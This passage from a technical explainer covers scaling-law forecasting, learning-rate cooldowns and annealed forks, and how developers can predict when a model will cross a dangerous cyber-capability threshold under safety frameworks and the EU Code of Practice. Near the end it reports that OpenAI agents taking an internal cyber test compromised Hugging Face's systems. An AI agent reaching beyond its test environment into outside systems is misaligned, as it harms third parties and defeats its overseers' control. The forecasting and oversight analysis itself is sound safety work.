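4. Give every point its own cooldown, over the same share of the run and on the same data. Forks make this affordable. Tissue and colleagues calculate that 100 evenly spaced run lengths would take 5.05 million steps with separate cosine runs but 595,000 with forks that cool down over the last 10%. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's version of this, with five cooldown points for each combination of model size and learning rate. Cooldowns can still dominate the bill. They took up 79% of the compute in the experiments by Ajroldi and colleagues.

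5. Compare learning rates after the cooldown, and do so at more than one run length. In *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026), the best peak rate for a 125-million-parameter model with cosine decay was 0.008 for runs of up to 20,000 steps and 0.004 for 40,000.

6. If only unfinished runs are available, use them to choose a model size, not to forecast a loss. Cooling down a fork at the smallest and the largest size shows whether the gain is changing.

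7. Keep the largest runs out of the fit and use them to test it. Ajroldi and colleagues compared two formulas this way on their 1.7-billion-parameter model. The Chinchilla formula, $E + AN^{-\alpha} + BD^{-\beta}$, had a typical error of 0.0174 nats. A formula from *Skaling* (2026), $E + (AN^{-\alpha}+BD^{-\beta})^{k}$, reduced it to 0.0056 by letting the benefit of more data depend on model size.

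8. Repeat the fit without the smallest runs. If the exponent moves, the cause may be a setting that suits only some sizes, as Kaplan's warmup did. It may also be real, since *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) separates bias from frozen settings from an exponent that truly drifts with scale. Retuning the small runs helps to tell the two apart.

### Adding a second fit from loss to scores

Forecasting a benchmark score usually requires a second formula that converts the predicted loss into a score. This formula magnifies errors in the predicted loss, so an excellent loss forecast can still give a useless score forecast for a test like GSM8K. For example, a 0.5% error in a predicted loss of 2.5 nats per token is 0.0125 nats per token. If a question has only one acceptable answer, 100 tokens long, the predicted probability of success would be off by a factor of $e^{1.25}$, or about 3.5.

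Mixing schedules adds a bias that more data points will not average out. Wen and colleagues argue that a cooldown mainly helps with inherently uncertain tokens. If so, a fall of 0.05 nats during a cooldown may raise a factual score by less than the same fall from longer training. If the second fit mixes raw checkpoints with finished models, two models with the same loss can have different scores for reasons unrelated to size. New data in the cooldown cause a similar problem, since mathematical text can raise a maths score severalfold while barely changing the average loss on web text.

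Bu and colleagues avoid the second formula by fitting the scores directly. They convert accuracy on HellaSwag into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and find that these curves collapse as well. But HellaSwag scores tend to improve steadily as the loss falls. A score that stays near chance in every small model provides almost no information for such a fit, and Porian and colleagues point out that most such abilities do not emerge at the sizes they trained.

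## Forecasting when a dangerous capability will arrive

Scaling laws forecast average loss far better than they forecast individual skills, but developers have to forecast some skills because safety rules depend on them. For example, a model that can break into a well-defended computer network needs stronger safeguards than one that cannot.

Developers and governments need different forecasts. A developer partway through a training run needs to know what the model will be able to do when training ends. The evidence is a checkpoint, often taken while the learning rate is still at its peak, so the schedule can account for much of the gap between the checkpoint's score and the final one. A government planning its defences wants to know when some future model, from any company, will cross a capability threshold. Its evidence is a series of released models, most of which had finished training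 before anyone published their scores.

### A trend across released models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts how well AI agents built on future models will do on three benchmarks. It came from a project with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. An agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools over many steps. Of the three benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, Cybench of cybersecurity exercises, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research tasks on which human experts score 1.

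Their method has two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date $t$. The rating $R$ comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score $s$:

$$R = a + bt, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(cR+d)}}.$$

They chose this method after comparing six methods on 38 older models and six other benchmarks. They fitted each method to the earlier models, then used it to predict the scores of the best later ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. The "general score" is a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks.

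| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The general score did best, but Pimpale and colleagues used the rating because almost every leading model has one. They could not use compute because most leading companies no longer publish it. Some of their test periods lasted only two months, so these errors may understate the error of a forecast a year ahead.

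Combining the two steps shows why the schedule matters less here:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = (ca+d) + cb\,t.$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. If every company finishes its models in a similar way, the cooldown raises every model's log-odds by a similar amount. This increase changes the first bracket but not the slope $cb$, and the fitted line already includes it. An error of $\Delta$ in one model's log-odds moves that model by $\Delta/(cb)$ along the time axis.

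On Cybench, the forecast for the best agents rises from 66% in January 2026 to 90% in December, a slope of about 0.14 log-odds per month. Suppose a forecaster plots a raw checkpoint that scores 8%, when the finished model would score 25%. The gap is 1.34 log-odds, so the checkpoint would appear almost ten months behind the finished model. Plotting finished models avoids this error.

The schedule can still distort the trend if companies change how they run the final stage of training. If many began in the same year to save their best data for the cooldown, scores would show a one-time rise, and a line fitted through that year would be too steep.

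Released models are also not always final. For example, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. Two equally capable checkpoints could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so this result alone doesn't show that the later one was better. But the later checkpoint also solved a simulation of an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

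### How the forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for a simple agent, with three tools and a limit of 50 messages, and for the best published agents.

| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Later mark | Expected date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90%, best agents | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
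| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90%, best agents | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0, simple agent | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The forecast of 87% was somewhat too high. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best results at the time. The 6-point miss is within the method's typical error in the earlier comparison. This is only one of five forecasts for that month, and it is for the best agents, not the simple agent.

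Other forecasts of cyber ability underestimated the pace of progress. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, and estimates the longest task a model can complete at a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and newer models then surpassed the earlier projections. Reaching tasks eight times as long takes three doublings, so the revision shortens the forecast from 24 months to about 14.

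That ten-month change is about as large as the error from plotting a raw checkpoint, but it can be explained without a schedule effect. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might speed up with the practice of training models to reason at length before they answer, which lets a model gain from extra computation while it works. Nearly all the models in their fit predated that practice.

### When the rules require a test

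The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

Companies that sign the Code have to make both kinds of forecast. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. This estimate may be a range or a probability distribution. They must also act before going further if they can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, which requires a judgement about the model they are developing.

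The Code requires tests during training as well as before release. Companies choose the trigger points for "lighter-touch" tests and must justify their choice. The Code lists elapsed time, training compute and stage of development among the possible triggers. Companies must do a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and another if later changes undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

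The Code does not mention learning rates or cooldowns. It mentions fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's full abilities, but only for the full assessment. A company could therefore satisfy the rule on tests during training by running an automated benchmark on a raw checkpoint.

The Code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, but doesn't specify its size. The margin must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. A developer could reasonably count the cooldown as one of those later improvements, and use the capability gap between checkpoints and finished models in earlier runs to set the margin.

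Companies also have their own frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's September 2023 policy as the first, followed by those of 11 other companies. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), including during a training run. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

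A compute trigger of this kind would miss a cooldown. If the cooldown takes up the last tenth of a run, it adds only 11% to the compute used so far, but the trigger is set off only by a 300% increase. A three-month trigger could fall before, during or after the cooldown. It would be better to test the model just before the cooldown and again just after it, which the Code allows but does not require.

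Periodic Risk Reports are now central to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, has sections on these reports and on their review by outsiders. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says that version 3.0 called for a report every three to six months.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a system needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches the "High" capability level, and also during development if it reaches "Critical". The second rule makes it important to forecast the finished model's capability, because a model could unexpectedly cross the Critical level during its cooldown, before the developers had the required safeguards. OpenAI also runs an alignment test that can block a model from internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The framework may change soon, since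 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version.

### A checkpoint that scores 8%

Suppose a company's alarm level on a cyber test is 20%, and a checkpoint from just before the cooldown scores 8%. In the company's earlier runs, the final stages of training multiplied the score on this test by 2 to 4. The forecast for the finished model is then

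$$8\% \times 2 = 16\% \quad\text{to}\quad 8\% \times 4 = 32\%.$$

The checkpoint is well below the alarm level, but the test can't rule out that the finished model will be above it. Crossing takes a factor of 2.5. If every factor between 2 and 4 is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a crossing is

$$\frac{\ln 4-\ln 2.5}{\ln 4-\ln 2} \approx 68\%.$$

The company could rule out a crossing only if the checkpoint scored below $20\%/4 = 5\%$. It should therefore use 5% as its alarm level for checkpoints at this stage and keep 20% for finished models.

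Multiplying scores stops making sense when they are high, because a score of 30% cannot quadruple. Multiplying the odds of success avoids this problem. A score of 8% means odds of 0.087, and odds two to four times as high give a score of 15% to 26%, a range that still includes the alarm level. If the company uses odds for the forecast, it should also measure the past factors in odds.

The forecast is also less certain when the test has fewer questions. If the checkpoint solved 8 of 100 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, and the forecast widens to between 8% and 60%. If it solved 80 of 1,000, the true rate is probably between 6.5% and 9.8%, and the forecast is 13% to 39%. These ranges are cautious because they combine the extremes of sampling error with the extremes of the factor. Adding questions is often the easiest way to narrow the forecast, if more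 of the same kind exist.

The range from 2 to 4 should also be based on enough earlier runs. If it comes from only three, the next run could easily fall outside it, especially if the company has changed the data it uses at the end of training. The factor should be measured on the same test as the forecast, because a cooldown that doubles one score may leave another unchanged.

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in 2026, though it published no multiplier. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early tests of Astra, an unreleased model, could not rule out the Critical level. The company tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had placed the model at the Critical level based on further tests. Acting on the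 first result gave OpenAI 25 more days to strengthen its safeguards.

### What annealed forks add and what they cost

With an annealed fork, the company can measure part of the factor it would otherwise have to assume. Suppose the run in the example will use 10 trillion tokens, with a cooldown over the last trillion. At 8 trillion tokens, the company cools down a fork over 200 billion tokens of the data planned for the end of the run. Suppose also that in earlier runs, finished models scored 0.9 to 1.4 times as high as forks made at the same point. The remaining difference comes from chance and from the main run's further training.

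| Fork's score | Forecast for the finished model | Conclusion at an alarm level of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12% to 18% | no crossing expected |
| 17% | 15% to 24% | crossing possible |
| 23% | 21% to 32% | crossing expected |

A checkpoint that scores 8% could produce any of the three fork scores, so the fork's result could change the decision in either direction. If the past range holds, a fork score below about 14% would rule out a crossing.

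One such fork uses 2% as many tokens as the whole run. Three forks from the same checkpoint, with the data in different orders, would use 6% and show how much the result depends on data order. Forks at four points in the run would use 8%. Longer cooldowns would use more tokens.

Short supervised fine-tuning of each fork before the test adds much less compute. Even the repeated search over learning rates described earlier would use only about 0.1% of this run's tokens per fork. Long reinforcement learning would take far more compute, and it may be the stage that matters most for an agent.

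Companies can save compute by starting with an average of recent checkpoints, which needs no extra training. If the averaged model scores far below the alarm level and the final training data are unlikely to help with the skill, the company can wait. Otherwise, it can make one fork, and repeat it only if the result is close to the alarm level.

Time may be harder to find than compute. Under the European Commission's Code, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is considered appropriate for most tests in a full assessment. If the run lasts 100 days and the cooldown starts on day 90, a fork that takes two days to train has to start by day 60 for the assessment to finish before the cooldown. The main run then has 40% of its training left, so the factor from fork to finished model will be larger and less certain. The alternative is to fork later and delay the cooldown until the results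 arrive, which a constant-then-cooldown schedule makes easier.

A fork can also be dangerous itself. If it crosses the alarm level, the company has the capability weeks before the main run would have produced it, so the company should train and test the fork under the safeguards that a model above that level would need.

### Effects that may be larger than the schedule

Tools and prompts can change a score as much as the final stages of training do in the example. Pimpale and colleagues scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified with a simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best public agent known to use the same model scored 62.2%. The schedule played no part in this difference because the model's weights were the same. The gap equals about eight months of progress on the trend forecast for the benchmark's best agents.

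Measured capability also depends on how much computation a model uses at test time. AISI plots progress through its simulated network attack against the number of tokens a model uses, up to 100 million per attempt. The same checkpoint can therefore cross an alarm level under one token limit but not under another.

These gains don't replace the gain from the cooldown, but the two shouldn't simply be multiplied, because they may overlap. A cooldown may fix small slips in a long task, and an agent that checks its work and tries again may fix many of the same slips. The safest way to measure the overlap is to test a raw checkpoint and its cooled-down fork with the same good tools. If the gap in performance is much smaller than with a simple agent, the company should use the smaller factor for the cooldown.

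Post-training makes the factor even less certain. Yano and colleagues found that fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of models with and without a cooldown, so a factor measured on base models is a poor guide for a checkpoint that will go through months of reinforcement learning. The company needs a factor from earlier runs in which both the checkpoint and the finished model went through comparable post-training, and few companies are likely to have many such runs.

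Companies also test finished models, whatever they forecast. The Code requires a full assessment before a model is released, so a forecast made during training can be too low without a dangerous model reaching users. A careful final test may be enough for a model that can do harm only when outside users have access to it.

A final test comes too late to prevent harm inside the company. OpenAI describes an incident in which its agents, while taking an internal cyber test, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to strengthen how it isolates and monitors its systems. Someone could also steal a finished model's weights before anyone has tested it. A forecast is most useful for these risks because the safeguards have to be ready when the cooldown ends.

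Some abilities will arrive without warning even if the schedule never changes, since they can emerge at very different times in runs that differ only in their random seed. Multiplying an earlier score by a factor can't predict such an ability, because four times zero is still zero. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If a checkpoint solves none of 100 tasks, its true rate could still be 3%, and a factor of 4 would raise that to 12%. If it fails in all of 12 attempts at one long task, the true rate could be as high as 22%, and the same factor would give 88%. These limits account only for chance in the test, not for a new circuit that forms afterward.

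### A jump between two finished models

In December 2026, AISI published a result that looks like a sudden jump. Its researchers had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through it, while two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault.

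The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the models more initial access than intended. Those conditions matter for judging how dangerous the models would be in practice, but if all the models had the same advantages, they don't explain the difference between the models.

Part of the abruptness may come from the scoring. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and if GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 22%. Suppose the attack has 30 independent steps that must all succeed. A 22% success rate then requires 95.1% reliability at each step, and a 78% rate requires 99.2%, so an improvement of about four percentage points per step would be enough to produce a result like this one. Real agents can retry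 failed steps, so this calculation shows only that a modest improvement could cause a large jump.

Tests with graded scores show large gains that are less abrupt. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several sets of cyber tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
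| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The score roughly doubled on most of these tests and rose 4.5-fold on the easy tasks. A forecaster who had seen only the graded scores would have expected a stronger model, but might not have predicted a jump from no successes to complete success on Zero Energy.

Counting the steps a model completes can give an earlier sign than counting complete attacks. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's previous network simulation, which has 32 steps, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If only complete attacks had been counted, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that failed at the first step.

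Public information is not enough to explain why the Astra models did so much better on Zero Energy. They may have had more pretraining, better data, longer reinforcement learning, a different final training stage, or several of these at once. OpenAI reports that Astra finds and exploits security flaws better than GPT-5.6 Sol and uses far fewer tokens, but does not attribute the gain to any part of the training.

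The comparison is between released models, so it is unlikely that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly because AISI tested it while its learning rate was still at its peak. The two models could still have had different cooldowns. Only OpenAI could separate the causes, by running checkpoints from before and after each training stage of both models through the same simulation, with the same tools and token budget.
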